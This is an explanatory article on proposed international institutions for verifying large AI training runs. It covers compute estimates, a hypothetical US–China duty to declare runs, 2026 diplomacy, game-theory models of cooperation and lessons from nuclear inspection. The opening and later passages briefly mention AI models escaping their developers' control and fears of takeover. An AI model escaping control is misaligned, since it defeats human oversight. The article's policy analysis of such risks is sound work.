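# Multilateral institutions for verifying large AI training runs and sharing information among states

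## Training runs, verification and the state of diplomacy

Verification of AI training runs means checking, on behalf of other states, whether a government and the companies under its jurisdiction build their most powerful AI models within agreed rules. A training run is the computation that gives a model its abilities. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They produce the models that worry governments most, because these models may help people attack computer networks or build biological weapons, or may escape their developers' control. A state that restrains its own developers has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Researchers have therefore proposed institutions through which several states would report their large runs, check one another's reports and share warnings. The proposals are modelled partly on the bodies that inspect nuclear facilities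 and chemical plants, but no such institution for AI is in operation. In 2026 the idea moved from research into diplomacy, after the heads of leading AI companies asked for ways to slow development and the United States and China opened talks on AI risks.

### What a large training run is

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each round consists of multiplications and additions, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of these operations, expressed in FLOP.

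A rough calculation shows why a large training run needs an industrial plant. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and in practice sustains perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand H100s running for ninety days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations (10^4 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds). A single chip would need almost 2,500 years to do the same work. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including servers, network and cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts continuously, about as much as ten thousand American households. The chips also have to exchange results in every round of training, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast cables and switches.

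Most software leaves no such traces. A programmer can write it on a laptop in any room and copy it at almost no cost. By contrast, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large training run needs chips from a concentrated supply chain, a great deal of power and much coordination, and that it generates evidence before the model is finished. This early evidence matters a good deal for a warning system. Once the run ends, its product is a file of parameters that anyone who holds it can copy like other software, and running a copy takes far less equipment than training the original did.

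Outsiders can see mostly the equipment. A satellite image of a data centre and its substation gives a fair idea of how much computing the site could do, but much less idea of what it is doing, since the same chips may be used to train a new model, run an old one for customers, or do computing for an intelligence agency. Much of the technical difficulty in checking a training run comes from this uncertainty about how the chips are being used.

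### Terms

The term "verification" is often used for three different activities. Monitoring means gathering evidence, such as chip logs, power readings or satellite images. Verification in the strict sense means judging from that evidence whether a state is keeping a rule. Enforcement means responding to a breach. Success at one does not ensure success at the next. The parties can have a flawless sensor record of a training run and still dispute whether the run broke the agreement, or they can agree that it did and take no action.

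A declaration is a state's own report of its chips, data centres or training runs. It gives inspectors a location and a claim to test. If a state reports a run at half its true size, genuine records from that data centre should show the discrepancy. With undeclared activity, inspectors have to find out whether any exists, and the records of declared sites provide no direct evidence of it. Inventories connect the two tasks because inspectors can compare the chips at declared sites with the total a country has acquired. If a country has acquired a million advanced chips and its declared data centres hold 800,000, inspectors need an explanation for the other 200,000.

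Such checks take place within what political scientists call an international regime. Stephen Krasner's standard definition, from 1982, is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures, written or unwritten, around which states' expectations converge in one area of their relations. For training runs, a principle might be the shared belief that a very large run can endanger people far beyond the country that hosts it. A norm would oblige a state to warn others before it starts such a run. A rule would set the size at which that duty begins, and a decision procedure would settle who rules on disputed cases. A treaty can supply rules and decision procedures quickly, but shared beliefs are harder to write down, and in 2026 the governments that matter most were still arguing about them.

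A multilateral institution is a narrower category. In a 1992 essay, John Ruggie required that it coordinate relations among three or more states under general principles of conduct, which apply to a class of actions regardless of the parties' particular interests. "Every member declares every run above the threshold" is such a principle. A collection of separate bargains in which one great power demands different reports from each partner would not meet Ruggie's criteria, even if fifty states took part.

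### An agreement to declare and monitor

Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, builds his article around a hypothetical agreement that he describes as deliberately demanding. The United States and China would have to declare in advance, and open to monitoring, any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Any other run above that threshold would be prohibited. Daley does not specify the threshold or the chips.

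Suppose an American laboratory plans a run above the threshold. The US government declares the run before it begins. National law requires the laboratory, its cloud provider and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by both governments receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it finds a discrepancy, it requests managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments have already agreed what counts as a significant breach and how to respond; Daley mentions closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as possible steps. Daley wants evidence to flow during the run, because if the secretariat discovers a forbidden run only after the laboratory has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes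 too late to warn the other government.

Daley chose a duty to warn over a cap, which would forbid runs above a certain size, because a duty to warn is less demanding for both sides. Both countries continue development without accepting a ceiling, and each gains some protection against surprise. A government that learns late of a rival's very large run may put money, chips and electricity into an emergency programme, and the rival may then do the same. Daley's bargain makes sense if a state could lose more from such a counter-mobilisation than it could gain by hiding its run. It also requires that both sides expect development to continue and that neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.

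The argument depends mostly on the condition about monopoly. If a large enough lead in AI gives its holder a durable and decisive advantage, a warning that gives the rival time to respond takes away part of what the leader hoped to win. The leader would then have no reason to sign an agreement that its rival would welcome. Daley does not claim to know whether a lead in AI would give such an advantage. He assumes that some bargain acceptable to both sides exists and asks what verification would then involve, because no monitoring system can give governments an interest in restraint if they lack one. He also allows that disclosure may reassure or destabilise, depending on how far states expect the race to be decisive. A government that believes the race is almost over might well respond to a rival's declaration by speeding up.

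Daley's bilateral arrangement is a simplification meant to isolate the bargain. A working version would need the cooperation of other states that host relevant chips, cloud services or parts of a training run spread over several countries. Otherwise a laboratory could escape the duty by renting computing abroad. Extending the duty to those states on the same terms would make the agreement a multilateral institution in Ruggie's sense. It would also bring in governments that have no frontier developer and mainly want to receive warnings.

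### Where governments stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, public documents show no agreement in force that lets one state check another's training runs. Some laws, including the European Union's, impose duties on companies whose models were trained with more than a set number of operations, but these laws give rival governments no access. In September the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the two governments' statements that mention exchanging views but not inspection. A September accord between the White House and six American companies is more detailed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end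 of the year to monitor the safety of their models. But the auditors work for the companies that hire them, and no foreign government takes part.

The pressure for something stronger came largely from the industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers sent the US government a letter known as *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodo is an engineering firm that makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial reason to stress that part of the letter, but its description of the tools is still useful. They would let an outsider confirm, for instance, that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training any, or that a training run follows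 an agreed program and uses agreed data. These tools are still at the pilot stage, and Amodo's own test system covers one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, far smaller than a site with ten thousand or more chips.

In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and more international cooperation. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he argued for a manageable pace of development and against a complete halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him. But Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", above all China, and he wanted that lead to be as large as possible.

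This condition raises Daley's doubt about the leading state again. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough and got no clear answer. Several told her that tighter export controls would make pacing more comfortable by putting the United States further ahead. She notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, while commentators have described China as catching up throughout. She concludes that anxiety about losing the race will keep increasing the lead that seems necessary, and that "get ahead first" can serve as a permanent argument against any limit. Her evidence from the conversations is anecdotal, and officials may have a figure in mind that they prefer not to share. But if she is right about the effect of this anxiety, a wider American lead would do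 little to make an agreement more likely. Under Daley's conditions, it could make one less likely, because a lasting monopoly would look more attainable.

Neither government welcomed the call for a slowdown. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, to say that the United States must beat China in AI and that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". Asked about the proposals in Beijing on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI industry behind technological barriers. The charge has some basis, since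 the essay called for both restraint and tighter export controls against China, which gives Chinese officials little reason to treat pacing as an offer of mutual restraint.

A third group of states wanted more than either of the other two. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such testing would examine what a model can do, whereas the example agreement would register the training run that produces the model, usually months earlier.

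Trump made the sharpest American statement on binding international rules on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The same day, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Trump and Xi's meeting.

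One day later Trump announced in Washington that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The two statements can be partly reconciled. Trump objected at APEC to worldwide regulation and to anything that stifles AI, and a two-party duty to declare large runs is not obviously either. Such a duty would still be a form of control, which he also rejected, and a multilateral version would come much closer to what he called globalist.

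The Shenzhen meeting produced one concrete understanding. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Krasner's terms, the agreement is a norm without a rule or a procedure.

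At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks within the next year. The framework would include independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a compact among the G20, the group of large economies over which Britain will preside in 2027. One of its four principles is independent verification of safeguards, according to bdnews24's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham said that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. As reported, neither plan includes a duty to declare training runs.

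On 2 December, senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown more openly than the foreign ministry had. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy and opposed restrictions that hinder their development. He advises the state and does not speak for it, though his view fits what Beijing had said in September. That view would count heavily against a cap on the size of training runs but less against a duty to declare them, since a state that declares its runs and opens them to monitoring may still make them as large as it likes.

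## Coordination and other kinds of cooperation problem

A duty to declare large training runs may be easier to accept than a cap, but two governments can both favour such a duty and still fail to establish it. They may want different versions of the rule, each may expect the other to cheat, or one may be content with things as they are. Political scientists use simple game-theory models to distinguish these situations, and several have argued that the form of an international institution should depend on the problem it has to solve. On that view, an agreement on training runs needs several different mechanisms because it has to solve several problems.

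### Focal points

The simplest problem is matching another person's choice. The economist Thomas Schelling explored it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by informally asking people how they would meet a stranger in New York City, with no agreed place or hour and no way to communicate. A majority of his small sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. When he asked people to call heads or tails to match an unseen partner, 36 called heads and 6 called tails. Noon is no better for a meeting than eleven, but people chose it because they expected others to expect it. Schelling called such a conspicuous solution a focal point.

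Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Armies did not use poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and he noted that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A compute threshold needs to be similarly easy to recognise. Legislators have so far preferred powers of ten. European Union law attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a Californian law uses 10^26. Engineers might make a good technical case for 3.7 × 10^25, but negotiators would then have to explain why the figure should not be 3.6 or 3.8. States could still disagree about which power of ten to use, because a state whose laboratories mostly train models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has an obvious reason to prefer the higher threshold.

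### Common interests and common aversions

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, asks why self-interested states with no government above them would create institutions. He reserves "regime" for patterns of behaviour that result from joint decisions. An arms race is not a regime because each side decides alone, even though its purchases respond to the other's. States also don't need a regime when independent choices already give everyone the outcome they like best, as Stein thinks happens in barter and in some disaster relief.

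A regime becomes useful when independent choices lead to a result that the parties would rather avoid. Stein distinguishes two such dilemmas. In a dilemma of common interests, the parties would all gain from the same outcome, but each has a reason to depart from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had. Stein calls the remedy collaboration, which requires the parties to define cheating precisely and watch for it. In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties share only the wish to avoid some outcome, such as two aircraft crossing paths at the same altitude. They need to coordinate on a rule, and once they have one, nobody gains by breaking it alone. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) notes that Stein classed the American–Soviet talks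 on limiting strategic arms and the International Coffee Agreement as collaboration, and product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic as coordination.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, complained that scholars had come to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the one problem of cooperation. He compared it with coordination on several dimensions, including the number of states involved, which is important for a multilateral institution. Every extra member of a prisoner's dilemma is one more state that may cheat unnoticed, so a promise of restraint would become harder to police as more states made it. With a common standard, any state loses more by abandoning it when there are more users, so a report format that the United States and China shared would become more secure as other states adopted it.

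### Four problems and their institutions

In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin (1992) distinguishes four cooperation problems and asks which of them multilateral institutions can solve. The tables below show two-state games and rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first in each cell. Martin also uses two-state games, though she acknowledges that multilateral cooperation involves more players.

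Collaboration has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get their second-worst outcome. The institution has to define racing, gather evidence and make cheating costly. Martin holds that multilateral arrangements suit coordination but are unlikely to be a feasible and efficient answer to collaboration, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for a worldwide agency. To punish a state that cheats, the others usually have to withdraw something from that state alone, and a principle of equal treatment for all members makes that difficult. Doubts about a state's reliability also favor bilateral arrangements. Martin observes that NATO, wary of the new governments in Eastern Europe after the Cold War, at first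 insisted on bilateral arrangements with them and kept them out of its multilateral framework.

In a coordination problem the states choose between two standards, here two formats for reports on training runs:

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A uses format Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. A prefers X and B prefers Y, but if both use X, B would lose by switching to Y. The institution has to give states a forum to agree on a standard and a place to publish it. It needs few inspectors, because a state that abandons the standard usually does so openly, hoping the others will follow.

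Suasion describes a lopsided situation. Suppose A needs data from a shared monitoring system so badly that it will pay for the system whatever B does:

| | B pays its share | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays its share** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **A does not pay** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

B knows that A will contribute, so it leaves A to do so alone. The only stable outcome gives B everything it wants and leaves A dissatisfied. Martin sees this pattern in NATO, where the United States carried a disproportionate share of the costs. A can change B's mind only with threats or promises about another issue. In the early Cold War, for example, Washington linked Marshall Plan aid to its European partners' cooperation in an embargo on high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc. An institution can help to arrange such side-payments and make the link between the two issues last. It also needs a way to monitor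 B, since B would still rather not contribute.

Assurance looks much like collaboration, except that the best and second-best outcomes have changed places:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither state wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word. But joint racing is also stable, because a state that expects the other to race does better to race as well. The parties lack reliable information about each other's actions and intentions, and the institution's main job is to supply it. The arrangements between Washington and Moscow for preventing accidental war are a common example. Stein doubted that such situations call for regimes, since the parties want the same thing. His doubt seems reasonable where a mistake would do little harm. But a state that could lose its security by misreading the other may race on a fairly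 small suspicion.

Michael Zürn, a German political scientist, expected institutions to form most readily around assurance problems, then coordination, then collaboration, and least readily around suasion. Researchers in Tübingen studied thirteen policy areas, most of them in East–West relations before 1989, and found that the type of problem explained regime formation well compared with rival explanations. However, all thirteen areas eventually produced a regime, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases where none forms.

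### How much trust restraint requires

Ranks are enough to identify an assurance problem, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival also has to consider how much better one outcome is than another. In the example agreement, restraint means declaring every run above the threshold, and racing means carrying one out in secret. Suppose the payoffs to a state are as follows:

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
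|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. The expected payoffs are:

- Restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is worth it if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that is only 60 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint will race, even though it prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. The rival can make the same calculation. If it suspects that the first government's confidence is below two-thirds, it will expect that government to race and will race too, confirming both sides' suspicions.

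Now suppose that the institution gives early warning. A state that learns of a rival's secret run while the run is still under way can start its own programme months sooner, so it loses less if its trust was misplaced. If the payoff from being the only state to show restraint rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoff of restraint becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. This is at least 2 + *p* once *p* reaches 1/2. Early warning therefore lowers the threshold for *p* from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before.

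The general formula is *p* = *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a state loses by restraining instead of racing when its rival races, and *G* is what it gains by restraining instead of racing when its rival restrains. In the first version, *L* is 2 and *G* is 1. Early warning cuts *L* to 1. The parties could also raise *G*, for instance by sharing safety research only with states that keep to the agreement. If that raised the value of joint restraint from 4 to 5, *G* would rise to 2 and *p* would again fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

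These results depend on the payoff of 3 for racing alone. If a secret lead is worth 5, racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and restraint yields 4*p*. Restraint would match racing only if *p* were at least 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so no level of trust is enough and the problem becomes one of collaboration. The early warning described above does not change this, because restraint then yields 1 + 3*p*, still one unit less than racing at every value of *p*.

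Monitoring can still change the problem if the other side can respond in time to reduce what the cheat gains. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding a secret run early enough for the deceived state to catch up, so that both get the joint-racing payoff of 2. The cheat can then expect 3.5 (the average of 5 and 2), and the deceived state 1 (the average of 0 and 2). Since 3.5 is less than the 4 from joint restraint, the parties are back in an assurance problem, and each must again be at least 2/3 confident that the other will show restraint. With these invented payoffs, monitoring makes no such difference if the chance of timely discovery is below one in three, because the cheat can then expect more than 4 and a state would gain by cheating even if it were certain of the other's restraint.

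A state may also not know its rival's payoffs. Suppose a state has the payoffs in the first table and believes there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival values a secret lead at 5. A rival of that type will race whatever the state does, so *p* cannot exceed 0.6, and the state will race as well. A fairly small doubt about the other government's ambitions can therefore defeat an agreement that both governments want. Inspectors can report on chips and training runs, but they have much less evidence of how highly a foreign leadership values winning.

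Writers on AI have used similar reasoning, at first mainly about companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: trust, a larger gain from joint cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller advantage from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. These correspond to *p* and the four payoffs in the table. The last condition helps because the worse an all-out race would be for a state, the less it loses by being the only one to hold back.

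*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race between states to superintelligence is an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that racing for a technology powerful enough to give a decisive advantage also risks war and loss of control, so a secret lead is worth less than it seems. The argument depends on governments believing in those dangers. A president who dismisses fears of an AI takeover as a hoax would presumably value a secret lead more.

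*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by taking less care. It finds that the danger may rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the finding applies most directly to disclosure without any promise of restraint. It does support Daley's concession that declarations may destabilise a race that states regard as decisive.

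### The tasks of the example agreement

Many of the details in an agreement to declare and monitor training runs are coordination problems. Analysts can compare an American report with a Chinese one only if both governments count operations in the same way, sort chips into the same categories and report at the same stage of a run. A state that intends to report honestly has no reason to use a unit that others cannot interpret, but one with something to hide may well prefer a vague unit, because it can then describe an undeclared run as a difference of interpretation. Negotiators who treat definitions as a formality could therefore reintroduce the collaboration problem.

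Setting the reporting threshold is also a coordination problem, though more is at stake in which threshold states choose. If governments want declarations they can compare, any common threshold is better than two incompatible ones. But a low threshold burdens whichever state has more mid-sized developers, and a high one could leave a rival's most worrying runs unreported.

Restraint may be either an assurance problem or a collaboration problem, depending on how decisive each government thinks a lead would be. Daley's bargain assumes that a lead will not last, which fits a payoff of 3 for a secret run better than one of 5. Officials within one government may disagree about this, and a striking new model could change their minds in a week while the treaty stayed the same. This favors monitoring strong enough to deter a tempted state, which would also reassure a willing one. Exchanging information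 alone would fail the first time the temptation grew. However, stronger monitoring costs more and exposes more secrets, and these drawbacks might keep a willing state from signing.

A leader that gains little from the deal poses a suasion problem. The fit with Martin's game is loose, because the state that is behind probably wouldn't declare its runs unless the leader did too. Still, one party is content without an agreement, and the other has to change that party's incentives. Suppose the leader gets 5 from an unmonitored race and 3 from the agreement, while its rival gets 1 from the race and 4 from the agreement. The rival gains 3 from the agreement and the leader loses 2, so a concession worth between 2 and 3 would leave both better off than the race. China, for example, might offer assured supplies of rare earths, minerals that American industry needs. If the leader expected to lose more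 than 3, compensating it would take more than the rival gains, and the rival could only try threats.

A leading state that takes a longer view might need less persuasion. Martin argues that powerful states find multilateral arrangements more attractive the more they value the future, and that these arrangements should survive shifts in power better than hierarchical ones. An American government that expected China to catch up might therefore want general rules in place first. This reasoning is sound for a state that expects to be overtaken, but it has little appeal for the officials Qian described, who want a wider lead before they discuss limits.

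States that rent out data centres could also pose a suasion problem. An agreement between the two main powers would make them safer, and they could profit from customers who wanted to avoid the agreement. The obvious incentive is to make their access to advanced chips conditional on cooperation, because these states cannot easily get the chips elsewhere.

### Winners, losers and delay

Stephen Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* is the best-known objection to the view that coordination is easy. Krasner argued that in broadcasting, satellite observation, telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, states fought over which of several workable arrangements to adopt, and seldom struggled to catch cheats. Power usually decided the outcome. A strong state could determine who took part, move first and leave the others to adapt, or use its power in other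 areas to make a rival's preferred arrangement unattractive. Weaker states did better over radio frequencies, because they could interfere with everyone else's signals.

The coordination table illustrates Krasner's point that one side can do better than the other even when both prefer agreement to chaos, since B gets 3 under format X and would have got 4 under format Y. Snidal thought the stability of an agreed solution would usually outweigh such grievances. Oran Young, another student of regimes, argued more hopefully that states that cannot foresee their own future position have a reason to choose rules that would be acceptable from several positions. Makers of a rule for training runs face much of that uncertainty, because nobody knows which country's laboratories will need the largest runs in five years. States' interests are clearer on other matters, such as where an institution has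 its headquarters. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and suggested basing it in Shanghai, and Washington is unlikely to consider the location a minor detail.

Fearon rejects treating each issue as a single type of game. Almost any treaty on arms, trade or the environment could take many forms, and the parties rank those forms differently, so they first have to bargain over terms. Most agreements also give someone an incentive to renege, so they need monitoring and enforcement. In Fearon's model, states bargain over a deal and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under its terms. He grants that a few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, may largely enforce themselves.

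Fearon's main result is that expecting a long future together makes cooperation easier to enforce but harder to agree on. A state that cheats today can lose cooperation for years, which deters cheating. But the parties will also have to live with the terms for as long, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 a year to a state, joint racing is worth 2, and better terms would add 0.5 a year. The state loses 2 for each year it holds out. If it expects the agreement to last three years, the better terms would add 1.5 in total, which is less than it would lose from a year's delay. If it expects twenty years, they would add 10, so it could hold out for almost five years and still gain overall, provided the other side then conceded. When both sides reason like this, they keep racing while they negotiate. Fearon suggests that his theory may explain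 the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory of cooperation did.

States would bargain hardest over a durable institution with a fixed threshold for training runs, and the models that worry governments could arrive before the talks end. A short agreement with a revision date would lower the stakes of each clause. But it would also do less to discourage cheating, because states would have less future cooperation to lose, so negotiators cannot simply choose the shortest term.

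Fearon's second criticism applies directly to the sums above. He says the theory gives no guidance on what states prefer, so analysts mostly end up arguing about which payoffs are right and what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in a given case. The difference between 3 and 5 for a secret lead was indeed an assumption. Analysts can still use the tables to find where they disagree. For example, two who argue over whether monitoring can work may find that they differ only about the value of a lead. Fearon accepts that the games have some heuristic use, and his objection is somewhat weaker if one applies them to single tasks within an agreement, which can be of different kinds, rather than to the whole agreement.

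### Other ways to sort cooperation problems

Another way to classify cooperation problems is by how individual contributions determine the total supply of a shared good. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that the underlying game depends on this relationship. For some goods, the total is the sum of all contributions. For others, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as with the lowest stretch of a sea wall, or the largest single effort is enough, as with the discovery of a vaccine. Preventing secret training runs resembles the sea wall to the extent that a laboratory can move its work to the least supervised country. No state then gains much by being stricter than the weakest member, and the members face something close to an assurance problem. Early warning is more like the vaccine, because one country with excellent satellites and intelligence could detect a run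 on behalf of everyone, but it would still have to choose to share what it finds. This classification highlights the role of the weakest host country, which a two-player table leaves out.

Designers can also try to change states' incentives to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals between members and non-members. Once enough countries had joined, staying out became costly, which partly turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Restricting chip sales to states outside a training-run agreement might have a similar effect. The strength of that effect would depend on how many chip makers took part, and the restrictions would put little pressure on a country that could produce its own chips.

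Some scholars doubt that interests explain enough. Haggard and Simmons, in *Theories of international regimes*, discuss game-theoretic accounts alongside structural, functional and cognitive ones. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, in a later book also called *Theories of international regimes*, divide the field into three schools, which emphasise power, interests and knowledge. Krasner's argument about communications fits the first school, and the four games belong to the second. The third studies how states form their views of their interests, which the games take as given. Its bolder members think states often act out a role more than they calculate their advantage.

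The knowledge school deserves serious attention for AI because the value of a lead depends so much on belief. If scientists from both countries persuaded their governments that a secret lead would fade within months, they might turn a collaboration problem into an assurance problem before anyone installed a sensor. It is less clear how to predict such a change, whereas the four games yield definite expectations once the payoffs are specified.

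### Legitimacy as a way to coordinate

Governments and citizens also have to decide which institutions deserve their support. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane treat this as a separate coordination problem. They define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, meaning that it may make rules and try to secure compliance, and that those it addresses have moral reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. Such an institution need not be fully just, so people who disagree about justice can still support one that is good enough. If they all withheld support until an institution met their own idea of justice, they could never support the same one and would lose the benefits that only a common institution can provide.

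The two writers propose several standards for this judgement. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It must respect the least controversial human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and follow its stated goals and procedures. It should be open enough for outsiders to check these things and contest its terms. Buchanan later called his position the metacoordination view. On this view, people who argue about legitimacy are trying to agree on which institutions to coordinate around, and they look for reasons that go beyond fear and narrow advantage.

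Suppose the United States and China jointly ran an agency that asked other states to report their chips and admit inspectors. It could do well on comparative benefit if the two powers passed on its warnings, since most governments have no other way to learn of a dangerous training run. It would fail on integrity if it inspected a small cluster in Brazil while the two powers quietly exempted their own military sites. Consent is harder to assess, because the United States would have agreed but dozens of other democracies would have had no say in the threshold. Other governments might reasonably accept the agency as a monitor of its two founders but not as a maker of rules for themselves.

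Most of the time, a small state will probably support the agency because it needs the warnings, whether or not it considers the agency legitimate. Legitimacy matters more when an ally or a major customer is accused. If the agency reported that China had hidden a large run, governments with very different policies towards China could act together on the finding, provided they had accepted the agency as the authority on such matters. If two powers ran the agency, however, the accused power would help to write the finding or could block it, and other governments might have nothing to act on.

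## What inspection achieved in arms control

An agency can settle a dispute between governments only if its inspectors can establish the facts. Over the past half century, inspectors of nuclear material, missiles and chemicals have generally done well at sites that states declared but poorly at sites they hid. In recent years, inspectors have also lost access to some of the countries that matter most.

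### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the most extensive inspection system. States that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and they must let the agency check all their nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the routine. A state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and certain waste sites. The operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors visit to compare those accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

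The basic sum resembles a shopkeeper's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and holds 82 kg at the end. Eight kilograms are missing. The IAEA calls that amount of plutonium a significant quantity, its estimate of what a state needs for one bomb. The figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Baker reports that critics think half or even an eighth of these amounts could be enough. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

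The agency also tries to inspect often enough to discover a theft before the state could turn the material into a weapon, which means every month, three months or year, depending on the material. Under the agency's glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, planners assume that the state has already built the secret workshops it needs and tested the other parts of the bomb. Inspectors of AI would need a deadline based on similar worst-case assumptions. A ninety-day training run could begin and end between two annual inspections, and the finished model would need no further assembly.

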